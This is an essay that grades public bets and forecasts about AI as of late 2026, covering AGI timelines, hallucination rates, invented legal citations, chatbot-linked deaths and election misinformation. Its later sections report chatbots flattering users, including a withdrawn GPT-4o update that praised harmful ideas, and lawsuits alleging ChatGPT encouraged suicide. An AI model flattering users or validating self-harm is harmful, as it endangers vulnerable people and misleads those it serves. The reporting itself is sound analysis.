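| Task | Likely standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the plot and characters | Unclear. Models can answer questions about videos, but knowing when to laugh is hard to test. |
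| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Probably met. |
| Write obituaries of New York Times quality without obvious hallucinations | Unclear. Hallucinations are rarer but persist. |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Probably not met. Models still struggle to work out the rules of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Unclear. Software can check that a case exists, but judges will differ on what is persuasive. |
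| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Unclear. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but "bug-free" is a very high standard. |
| Write a Pulitzer-quality book with little human help | Probably not met. |
| Write an Oscar-quality screenplay with little human help | Probably not met. |
| Make a Nobel-quality scientific discovery with little human help | Arguable. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is a strong candidate if mathematics counts. |
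| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably met. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far larger than the bet requires. |

The mathematics task became easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The test is now 20 papers that rely only on results already in formal libraries, and the AI has to get all 20 right.

Brundage wins if AI does at least eight of the ten tasks, so he loses if it fails at the video game, the book and the screenplay. AI has made much more progress since 2024 than most forecasters expected, but much of it has been in mathematics and code, which cover only a few of the tasks. Marcus is still more likely to win, but less so than before. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he had predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

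### Two offers to Elon Musk

Marcus has twice offered to bet against Musk, who replied to neither offer. In 2022, after Musk said he expected AGI by 2029, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 on five tasks in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of them in 2029. Four of the tasks reappear in the bet with Brundage, and the fifth was to cook competently in any kitchen. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the money and others joined in, raising the total to $500,000. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) wrote that Musk should take the bet if he believed what he said.

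The second offer followed a stronger claim by Musk, who guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, as *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reported. Marcus offered $1 million in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised it to $10 million. Marcus pointed out that to win he would need only one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not, and said he wouldn't take the bet either if he were Musk.

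Marcus would have won the second bet, because people were still far better than AI at ARC-AGI-3's games three months after the deadline. He would probably lose the first. AI can probably already do two of the five tasks, the novel and the proofs, and it has until 2029 to do a third, either the film or the code. In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of the tasks before 2030. In June 2024 Marcus clarified that one system must do all three, which makes the bet harder for Musk to win, though it fits the idea of general intelligence.

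Musk's silence is weak evidence about what he believed. Half a million dollars is a trivial sum to him, while losing in public would be embarrassing, so he had little reason to accept even if he thought he would win. The offer is better evidence about what Marcus believed, because he was prepared to lose a sum that mattered to him.

### Which disagreements become bets

The side that expected faster progress won every settled bet, and Barnett is far ahead of Caplan. All four bets depended on the same general improvement in AI between 2022 and 2025, so they are not independent tests.

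The results also leave out the boosters' worst forecasts. Musk's claim about 2025 would have been a clear loss, but he never accepted a bet on it. The people who did bet on fast progress had usually picked modest claims, such as three pictures out of five or two milestones out of seven. A post on a statistics blog, *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, notes that the public hears about some bets and not others, that some people bet to make a point, and that anyone willing to bet may know something the other side doesn't. Barnett and Besiroglu's experience fits the last of these, since people who knew the benchmarks better could see that the terms were poor.

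People also bet on what they can judge, such as exam marks and benchmark scores, so these bets were mostly about capability. Even so, settling a bet about five pictures took a referee, a panel of raters and three years of argument. Bets about AI's effects on the economy are rarer and take much longer to settle. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes one he made with Barnett in 2023. Barnett wins if world output rises more than 30% above its previous peak in a single year before 2043. They set the stakes in shares of an index fund, so that neither loses by having money tied up for twenty years.

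A similar bet from August 2026 has a nearer deadline. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that, by the end of 2033, US output per person will have grown by at least 15% within a year. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it will not. At these odds, MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%, so someone could take that side and still think explosive growth is unlikely.

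## Predicted dates for human-level AI

Musk accepted neither of Marcus's bets, but he and several others who expected human-level AI soon had publicly named dates. AGI has no agreed definition, so some forecasters supplied their own and others avoided the term. Each verdict below applies to the claim as its author worded it.

| Forecaster and date | Claim | Deadline | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
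| Dario Amodei, August 2023 | In an hour's talk, a model will be "basically like a generally well educated human" | August 2026 | Right |
| Elon Musk, November 2023 | AI will match J.K. Rowling as a novelist, "or discover new physics, or invent new technology" | November 2026 | Partly right |
| Siqi Chen, November 2023 | People will "either be dead or have a god as a servant" | November 2026 | Wrong |
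| Brian Chau, 2023 | AI progress is "slowing down or close to slowing down" | Already true in 2023, or soon | Wrong |
| Brian Chau, 2023 | The chance of AGI by 2043 is under 5% | 2043 | Open |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI will be "smarter than any one human" | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Models will plausibly do an AI researcher's job | End of 2027 | Open |
| Sam Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence is possible in "a few thousand days" | 2030 to 2038 | Open |
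| Dario Amodei, October 2024 | "Powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026 | None | Open |
| Aidan McLau, 2024 | A 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model solves a Millennium Prize problem | End of 2025 | Late |

### Musk's two deadlines

According to Morris, Musk made his April 2024 guess about the end of 2025 in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's wealth fund. BusinessLive (2024) quoted a looser version from the same interview, in which Musk said that AGI, if it meant "smarter than the smartest human", would come "probably next year, within two years". The looser version moves the deadline from December 2025 to April 2026, and both dates have passed.

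He must have meant more than knowing more facts than any person, since ChatGPT already did when he spoke and he placed the event in the future. A system smarter than the smartest human should at least manage work that ordinary people do. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm that Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, handed over to an AI manager called Mona in 2026. Mona found an electricity supplier and hired two baristas. It also invented a floor plan for the café's outdoor seating application and ordered 120 eggs, though the café could not cook them, a mistake a sensible person would not have made. After two months, $2,000 of the original $18,000 was left, but the losses prove little because most new cafés run by people fail too.

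AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the claim "Missed". *2025 in AI predictions* calls it "mostly false" and adds that the models' uneven abilities make the claim hard to judge.

Musk's earlier claim needs more care. At a New York Times event in November 2023, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin asked him how soon AI would be "smarter than the smartest human at anything". According to the transcript published by Rev (2023), Musk answered that it might not surpass people equipped with computers by then, and offered a lower standard. AI was "less than three years" from writing as good a novel as J.K. Rowling, discovering new physics or inventing new technology. The three years ran out last month, with different results for each part:

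- **The novel.** No AI-written novel has clearly reached Rowling's standard, though people would disagree about how to judge one. In early 2026 Amodei named writing a novel among the few things he was slightly unsure AI would master even in ten years, because it is hard to verify.
- **New physics.** The nearest candidate is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, but physicists already had the equations, so it is a discovery in mathematics.
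- **New technology.** This could hardly fail. The phrase covers everything from a fusion reactor to a small program, and models write new programs all the time.

Musk joined the three feats with "or", so his prediction literally required only one of them. If each had an independent one-in-three chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, while the chance of all three would be about 4%. A listener who heard three impressive feats would probably have thought the claim much bolder than it was. "Partly right" seems fair, because AI began to make major discoveries before the deadline, though in mathematics, which he hadn't mentioned.

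Siqi Chen's deadline fell in the same month. People are still alive, so his claim holds only if AI has become the godlike servant he predicted. A servant that sometimes forgets to order the coffee, as Mona did, would fail any reasonable test of that.

### A Millennium Prize problem in 2025

In late 2024 the AI developer Aidan McLau gave a probability of 0.6 that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so his Brier score is (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%.

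OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than nine months after his deadline, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut that proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

Most experts made a much larger error in the other direction. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem of this kind was about 2054 (cited in Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Todd, who writes about AI timelines and expected faster progress than most, had himself put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

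Who did better depends on the deadline in the question. A hypothetical researcher who in 2024 gave a 2% chance of a solution by the end of 2025 and 5% by the end of 2026 would score 0.0004 on the first question, easily beating McLau, and 0.90 on the second. McLau would score 0.16 or better on the second, because his probability for the longer period cannot have been below 60%. Averaged over both questions, McLau gets at most 0.26 and the researcher 0.45. A list that includes only the 2025 question would make the researcher look like the better forecaster.

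The programmer Victor Taelin made a similar claim and defined AGI unusually clearly, as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant, such as Lean, as competently as he could. He offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. The company missed that date, but eleven months later Claude helped to produce a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AGI therefore now exists by Taelin's definition, though few people would use the word that way.

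### A well-educated person for an hour

In August 2023, Amodei guessed that within two or three years a model might pass for a well-educated person in an hour-long conversation. Of the predictions whose dates have passed, this is the only one that clearly came true.

Wiblin's account of GDPval, an OpenAI test, provides evidence for Amodei's prediction. People with at least 14 years' experience in 44 occupations designed the tasks. In September 2025 the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, judges preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. The later judges were themselves AI models, so the figure may overstate Claude's performance, but sounding well educated for an hour, as Amodei predicted, is a lower standard than beating a professional. Someone trying to expose the model's weaknesses could still do so within the hour, for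 example with an unfamiliar puzzle game, but Amodei didn't claim that a model would pass that kind of test.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave two reasons why such a model might not yet transform AI research or the economy. One was that a research laboratory gains little from a system that is better than the average person at everything, because it needs one that can speed up the work of the thousand best experts. The other was that companies take time to fit a chatbot into their work. Both reasons have held up. He also suspected that all the higher thresholds would come "within a few years", which is too vague to grade.

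### Powerful AI and a few thousand days

Amodei's next date is harder to score. In October 2024, his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* suggested that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026. He gave an earliest date but no latest one, so the claim will still be defensible if 2026 ends without powerful AI. In January 2026, he still described it as lying ahead, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power".

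Anthropic offered a version in 2025 that outsiders can grade. It expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 and listed what such a system would be able to do:

| Ability on Anthropic's list | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | AI has done so in mathematics, but not yet in most other fields. |
| Use every interface available to a person doing digital work | Partly. Models can use chat programs and software tools but make odd mistakes. |
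| Work alone on complex tasks for hours, days or weeks | Largely met in programming, where models often finish tasks that take a professional 12 to 24 hours. |
| Interface with the physical world | Limited. Mona ran its café through two human baristas. |

Models do much worse on long, untidy office work. Wiblin cites AA-Briefcase, a test in which models do a month's work in fields such as product management, sorting through thousands of messy files. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, but completed everything in a task only about 3% of the time. With a few months left, at least the first item in Anthropic's forecast looks likely to be late.

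Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible within a "few thousand days" but proposed no test for it. About 800 days have passed since.

OpenAI expects AGI much sooner. According to PCWPlus' *Jensen Huang szerint már itt van az AGI*, a Hungarian report from August 2026, the company expects to have an internal system by the end of 2026 that Altman would call AGI. Because the system would be internal and the standard is Altman's own opinion, OpenAI could announce success without outsiders being able to confirm it.

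### Grading *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner's essay makes enough predictions with dates that people have published scorecards for it. In one from June 2026, two years after the essay came out, three of eight predictions were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade. The last column gives updated grades.

| Prediction | Grade in June 2026 | Standing in December 2026 |
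|---|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates in knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track | Partly right. They do on well-defined tasks but not in whole jobs. |
| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | On track | Still on track |
| Investment in AI accelerates enormously | On track, and ahead of his figures | Right so far |
| Open models fade, and secret algorithms give America a lasting lead | Wrong | Wrong |
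| Models do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open | Open, and more likely than in June |
| The US government starts an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open | Open |
| AI research by AI sets off an "intelligence explosion" between 2027 and 2029 | Too early | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early | Too early |

According to the scorecard, the best open models, which anyone can download, were three to six months behind the leading private ones. A critic replied that investors would hardly put so much money into private laboratories unless those laboratories had a lasting lead. The scorecard's compiler answered that a private lead can be worth a lot of money even if rivals catch up within months. Aschenbrenner's argument for guarding the laboratories' secrets depends on a lead much longer than a few months. The compiler promised to reopen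 the verdict if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

The prediction about AI researchers matters most, because the two after it depend on it. In June the scorecard's objection was that no model had carried out a research project from start to finish without help. Since then AI has produced hundreds of new mathematical results, which weakens the objection, though proofs are much easier to check than choices of research direction. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before. That falls short of Aschenbrenner's prediction, since a company can double its speed with models that assist its researchers without replacing them.

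In July, Wiblin called fully automated AI research "imaginable" in 2027 and "plausible" in 2028. On that view, Aschenbrenner's predicted date is more likely to be a year or two too early than right, but there are almost 13 months left before it passes.

Stephen Witt of the New Yorker, quoted in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026), graded Aschenbrenner more generously. He listed four of Aschenbrenner's predictions and wrote that all of them had come true. Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027, spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defense budget, Chinese spies would target AI companies, software firms would struggle, and AI would outperform people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. The fourth prediction is true of mathematics but too broad, since people with PhDs remain much better at learning ARC-AGI-3's games.

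Aschenbrenner's investment fund had gained 88.5% for the year by late November, according to Varun, despite losing about $35 billion in July. Witt describes the strategy as buying the suppliers of data centres and betting against software companies. The fund's profits are evidence that he was right about spending and software firms, but not that a model will do a researcher's job, which investors can't yet trade on.

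### Forecasts of slow progress

In 2023 the writer Brian Chau argued the opposite, that AI progress was slowing down or about to, according to *2023 in AI predictions*. He was wrong. METR measures the length of the programming tasks that models complete half of the time, based on how long the tasks take a professional. According to Wiblin, that length doubled every seven months until the middle of 2024 and every four months after that, which raised its yearly growth from a factor of 3.3 to a factor of 8. Programming is what models do best, so this exaggerates the overall pace, but the broader Epoch AI index also sped up.

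Chau concluded that economic forecasters should assume AI capabilities close to those of 2023. That assumption proved wrong, but Todd notes that large effects on GDP and employment have not appeared.

His estimate for 2043 cannot be checked yet, and neither can Sanders's estimate of a less than 1% chance by the same year, Hanson's prediction of "Centuries", or the median date of about 2075 from a writer called Tsvi.

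Each year without AGI is only very weak evidence for these forecasters. Suppose someone in 2023 thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, with the same risk each year. That person would have given a probability of 0.5^0.3, or 81%, to the first three years passing without AGI. Sanders would have given more than 99%. The absence of AGI so far therefore favours Sanders by a factor of only about 1.2. It would favour him by a factor of about 10 over someone who had given AGI a 90% chance of arriving by now.

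Someone who expected AI to solve a Millennium problem in 2054, and AGI only after that, should now expect AGI sooner, because AI solved one 28 years earlier than they expected. How much sooner depends on whether progress in mathematics carries over to work that can't be checked automatically. Wiblin considers this unresolved and gives it as one reason AGI might still be a decade or more away. Another is that by 2030 the AI industry will be using a large share of the world's chip and memory output, so computing power can't keep growing at its present rate.

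A skeptic's evidence can change quickly. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI programmer, called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade of work. Two months later, after trying the new ones, he wrote that they were "rocking the profession". He had changed his mind about programming agents, but a decade to AGI may still be about right.

### Late arrivals and moving definitions

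In many cases where a predicted date was missed, much of the predicted content arrived soon afterwards. McLau's Millennium problem prediction is the clearest example. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, gives a rough measure of the delay. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical forecasts with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, newer data suggested 75%.

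At a constant pace, the conversion is simple:

actual delay = predicted delay / pace

In the scenario, AI automates all coding by about January 2027, 21 months after publication, and reaches superintelligence about 11 months later. At 65% of that pace, those milestones would come 32 and 49 months after publication, in late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would come in about August 2027 and the autumn of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power to slow, which would push the dates back, while AI's help with AI research would bring them forward.

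Todd found something similar when he looked back at the previous 18 months. He writes that readers would have done well to take AI executives' "six months" to mean six to 18 months. That rule describes a period of unusually fast progress, and it is most useful for claims about specific abilities. It doesn't help with Musk's "smarter than any one human", because a delay can only be measured once people agree that the event has happened.

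Changing the definition of AGI can also make it seem to have arrived already. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is the best example. A November 2023 news text archived by News Sniffer reports that he put AGI at least a decade away, but it paraphrases him and doesn't include his definition, so the prediction can't be judged fairly. According to Duprey's *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”* (2026), Huang announced its arrival in September 2026 in response to news that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on Nvidia's chips. He had also done so earlier that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Neither the chips used to train a model nor the popularity of a product measures what AI can do.

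Amodei's forecast about programming shows a subtler version. In 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In early 2026, on Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential*, he said this had happened at Anthropic and some of its customers, but called it "a very weak criterion". He then listed stronger ones:

1. AI writes 100% of the code.
2. AI does 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing and writing memos.
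3. AI does all of those tasks.
4. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

He complained that he had said the first of these and people had heard the last. He has a point, since his original words were about code. But AI Forecast Ledger marks the forecast "Missed", and *2025 in AI predictions* calls it false in the relevant sense because lines of code are a poor measure. Anthropic's own figure for merged code was still 80% in mid-2026. Anyone planning a career around the forecast in 2025 needed to know which of these criteria he meant.

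It is safest to define AGI before predicting its date, but not all forecasters do. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the latest State of AI Report ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" and no definition, although the report's stated policy is to grade a prediction with several conditions on all of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel of experts and superforecasters defines AGI as a system that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel's median date is 2050, though it answered in April and May 2026, before this year's largest AI results in mathematics.

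Kokotajlo's own forecast is for a different milestone. He expects that in 2028 an AI will be able to take over all the coding at an AI company. If a company had such a system at the end of that year, but the system managed a café as badly as Mona did, Kokotajlo's forecast would be right, the LEAP panel would say that AGI had not arrived, and nobody could grade a prediction that used the term "AGI" without defining it.

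## Predicted errors and harms

Hallucination is easier to define than AGI, and in 2023 and 2024 several people predicted when it would disappear. Skeptics expected it to persist. Marcus also predicted specific harms, including large-scale misinformation and a death linked to a chatbot.

### Dates for the end of hallucination

In June 2023 Ganesh Bagler, who was trying to get AI systems to invent South Asian recipes, asked Altman at a university in Delhi about hallucinated ingredients. Altman said OpenAI would get the problem to "a much, much better place" in a year and a half or two years, and that people would no longer be talking about it by then. O'Brien (2023) reported the exchange in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT...*

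Suleyman, who was then running the startup Inflection AI, was bolder that October. He expected the field to "largely eliminate hallucinations entirely", "probably in the next two years", according to the transcript from The Economic Club of New York (2023). He added that models would soon have very few unintended biases.

Raza Habib, a co-founder of the startup Humanloop, set the shortest deadline for solving AI hallucinations and gave the most specific reason. In April 2024 he said it would take less than a year, according to *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (Royle, 2024). Habib said that a model fresh from next-word training is surprisingly well calibrated, meaning its stated confidence in an answer is a good guide to whether the answer is true, but that training it on human preferences undoes this. If developers could preserve the calibration,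 a model could tell users when it was unsure.

Skeptics attributed the errors to how language models work. In August 2023, Marcus wrote in *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* that he saw "no reason to think that the hallucination problem will be solved soon". He said that developers had built the technology on autocompletion instead of factuality, and that he had been complaining about such errors for 22 years while others kept promising a solution. Bender, the linguist, told O'Brien that language models only ever make things up, so when their text is correct, "that is by chance". Chance cannot explain a model whose confidence tracks the truth, like the one Habib described. Bender also predicted that even if developers made the models right more often, the remaining errors would probably be in obscure matters, where readers are less likely to notice them.

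| Forecaster and date | Claim | Deadline | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, June 2023 | Hallucination will be in "a much, much better place", and people will have stopped talking about it | December 2024 to June 2025 | Partly right |
| Emily Bender, August 2023 | "This isn't fixable" | None | Open |
| Emily Bender, August 2023 | The errors that remain will be harder for readers to notice | None | Right |
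| Gary Marcus, August 2023 | Nobody will solve hallucination soon | None | Right |
| Mustafa Suleyman, October 2023 | Developers will largely eliminate hallucination | October 2025 | Wrong |
| Raza Habib, April 2024 | Developers will solve it within a year | April 2025 | Wrong |

The table leaves out the boldest forecast because the only account of it comes from Marcus, who disagreed with it. He recalled that in 2023 Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, offered to bet any amount that hallucinations would go away in three months, then declined a $100,000 bet, according to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025).

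Some insiders were as cautious as the skeptics. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told O'Brien that models which predict the next word would always get some of those predictions wrong.

### Lower rates and solutions

"Solved" could mean that a model never hallucinates, or that it does so too rarely to matter. In the talk *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, the mathematician Atsushi Suzuki accepts that some hallucinations are unavoidable but argues that this cannot explain the trouble people have with LLMs in practice. A proof that every model must get some questions wrong does not show how often people will ask those questions. Bender's "This isn't fixable" could therefore be true in the strict sense but matter little to users.

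For most users, the practical test of a model is whether they can stop checking its answers, and even the best models fall short. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that in November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded a hallucination rate of 4.2% on factual questions for an unreleased Google model. That was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The comparison needs such a threshold because a model that declined every question would never hallucinate. Small risks add up, as in LeCun's argument about tokens. At a 4.2% rate, a document stating ten independent facts would have about a 35% chance of getting at least one wrong. The chance is lower if errors cluster, but a careful reader would still check the document.

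Owen Queen of Stanford and a colleague collected 50 widely cited quirks of language models that researchers had described between late 2022 and late 2025, then gave the original prompts to twenty models released from mid-2024 to late 2026. The Russian science writer Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports that nearly half of the quirks had practically vanished from newer models, after about 16 months on average, and that the newest models almost never invent references. A particular failure cited by skeptics is therefore likely to become outdated quickly. However, about 60% of the flaws were still noticeable two years after publication, and three had grown stronger. A stereotyped description of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years, which counts against Suleyman's forecast about bias.

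People still published false references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references in 2025 alone were hallucinated. These false references were most common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and among small teams of early-career authors. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them.

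The two results are compatible because they count different things. Queen's test measured how often a model makes a reference up when someone gives it a prompt. Yin's audit counted the inventions that survived into papers, a number that also depends on how many authors use AI, which models they use and how many of them check:

false references published = references written with AI × share invented × share nobody corrects

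If the share of references that models invent falls from 5% to 1% while authors use AI for ten times as many references, the number of invented references published doubles. Better models can also cause a larger share of errors to go uncaught, because people check less when they rarely find a mistake. A March 2026 paper, described in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), looked at why service workers neglected to check AI output and found the main reason was that nobody was paying attention to the errors.

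Suleyman's forecast was wrong on either count. His deadline was October 2025, the year of Yin's estimate. Varun Magesh and colleagues, in a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though these tools look up real documents before they answer. Suleyman spoke of hallucinations in general. His forecast would have been much more accurate if he had predicted only that the newest models would stop inventing references by the end of 2026.

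Altman's forecast was more modest and came closer. The problem has improved, although it is hard to say exactly when. He was wrong that people would stop talking about it, because judges began to discuss it regularly in the year of his deadline.

### Invented citations in court

In June 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan, P. Kevin Castel, sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The programmer Simon Willison suspected at the time that the story would spread widely and hoped it would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Willison (2025) called this assumption naive.

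The best count comes from Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris who started a database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were really an issue in court. It had 116 cases from 12 countries when Willison looked at it in late May 2025. By the end of December it had an estimated 712, about 90% of them from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives a total of 2,334 by November 2026.

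The number of new cases is now falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. At that pace the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Part of the fall may disappear if Charlotin later adds more decisions from these months. The 2026 figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. That is 232 more than the December 2025 estimate, so he has probably added many older decisions since then.

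The decline is probably real nonetheless, since lawyers are using AI more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. He also doesn't think "there are that many cases, all things considered". But the database includes only fabrications that a judge noticed and wrote about. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, though more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

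Professionals are still making the mistake. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited a nonexistent precedent in England's High Court. The newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the report.

The remaining errors are increasingly of the kind Bender described. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit wrote in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Hicks describes research by the legal technology company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. The shift is partly due to the fact that software can look up a citation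 in a database of 18 million and flag it if the case doesn't exist, but somebody has to read a real case to find out whether it supports the argument.

### A death linked to a chatbot

In December 2022, Marcus predicted in WIRED that the first death linked to a chatbot would occur in 2023, perhaps by suicide. He expected the cause to be hard to establish.

The first report, in the spring of 2023, was of a Belgian man who had died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot called Eliza, which ran on GPT-J, an open-source language model unconnected with ChatGPT. His widow was convinced he would still be alive without those conversations, and a mental-health professional also thought the chatbot was partly responsible. Marcus wrote in April that nobody could fully establish the cause, that the man had already been vulnerable and that the chatbot was certainly not wholly responsible.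 He considered its last replies incompetent, because a human professional might have recognised the danger and urged immediate care.

One of Marcus's readers, who agreed with him about the dangers, asked how chatbots differed from *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, Goethe's 1774 novel. The book allegedly set off a wave of suicides, yet few people would say that Goethe was wrong to publish it. Marcus had pointed to the number of people using chatbots and the intimacy that some of them develop with the program. Another difference is that a chatbot, unlike a novel, responds to what the person has just written, so its developer has a chance to make it respond differently to someone in danger.

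Marcus correctly predicted that people would link a death to a chatbot. Within months, a widow, a clinician and a Belgian minister had publicly done so. The stronger claim, that the chatbot caused the death, remains unsettled.

In *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, Marcus counted at least eight wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI. He also wrote about two teenagers, Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer III, and about Austin Gordon, an adult whose chat logs reportedly show that he tried to resist ChatGPT's encouragement to end his life. The lawsuits make allegations that courts might not uphold.

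The number of users makes the cause even harder to judge. When more than a billion people use a product, some of them will die by suicide in any week whether or not it affects them. A person's use of a chatbot before their death is therefore very weak evidence that the chatbot contributed. The content of the conversation logs is better evidence.

Chatbots could plausibly do harm by flattering users. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) warned that chatbots built to keep people engaged often validate what users think, which is risky for someone with a severe psychiatric condition. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model praised users' ideas, including harmful ones. According to Губайловский, the company admitted that it had relied too heavily on users' immediate ratings. In the Stanford test, the newest models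 were better at citing sources, but three flaws had grown stronger, including flattery, the trait that most concerns psychiatrists.

### Misinformation and the 2024 elections

Marcus expected other harms to be larger than deaths. In April 2023 he wrote that misinformation, cybercrime and lost jobs would probably each affect society more than bad medical or psychiatric advice from chatbots. He feared that large amounts of plausible misinformation could create general mistrust and might undermine democracy.

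The 2024 elections tested fears about AI-generated misinformation. About two months after the US presidential election, Marcus reviewed his predictions and wrote that such misinformation had become increasingly widespread, as he had warned, but that its effects had so far been "less than I feared". This is one person's impression, and nobody can observe how an election would have gone without the fakes. But it deserves some weight because he was conceding a point against himself in a review that otherwise found most of his predictions correct.

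The gap between the spread of fakes and their effect is not surprising, because a fake changes a vote only if a voter sees it, believes it and would otherwise have voted differently. Suppose that 10% of voters see a fake, 20% of those believe it and 1% of the believers change their vote. The fake then changes 0.02% of votes, enough to decide only an extremely close election. Generative AI makes fakes cheaper to produce, which mainly raises the share of voters who see one.

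In February 2023 Marcus had also warned that generative AI would corrupt the internet, and he later judged that this increasingly appeared correct. He did not say how much corruption he expected, so any amount of bad text could be said to confirm the prediction. In Yin's audit, which covers one part of the written record, the 146,932 invented references are 0.13% of the 111 million examined. The share for 2025 alone must be higher because the audit included earlier papers. The percentage is small, but the damage lasts because later readers and AI systems draw on the same literature. Yin also found that the invented references gave extra credit to already prominent scholars and to men.

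Fabricated quotations have also appeared in books and journalism. Axios reports that the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. Axios also says a journalist who covered AI lost his job after publishing quotations that an AI system had made up.

### One case and many cases

It is far easier to predict correctly that a harm will happen at least once than to predict how common it will be. If each of N users independently has a probability p of suffering a harm, the chance of at least one case is

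P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

ChatGPT had about 100 million users two months after its release. If each of 100 million users has a 1 in 50 million chance of suffering some harm within a year, about two cases will occur on average, and the chance of at least one is 86%. A thousand cases a year would require a risk 500 times higher. Two forecasters whose risk estimates differed by that factor could both confidently predict at least one case, and both would probably be right.

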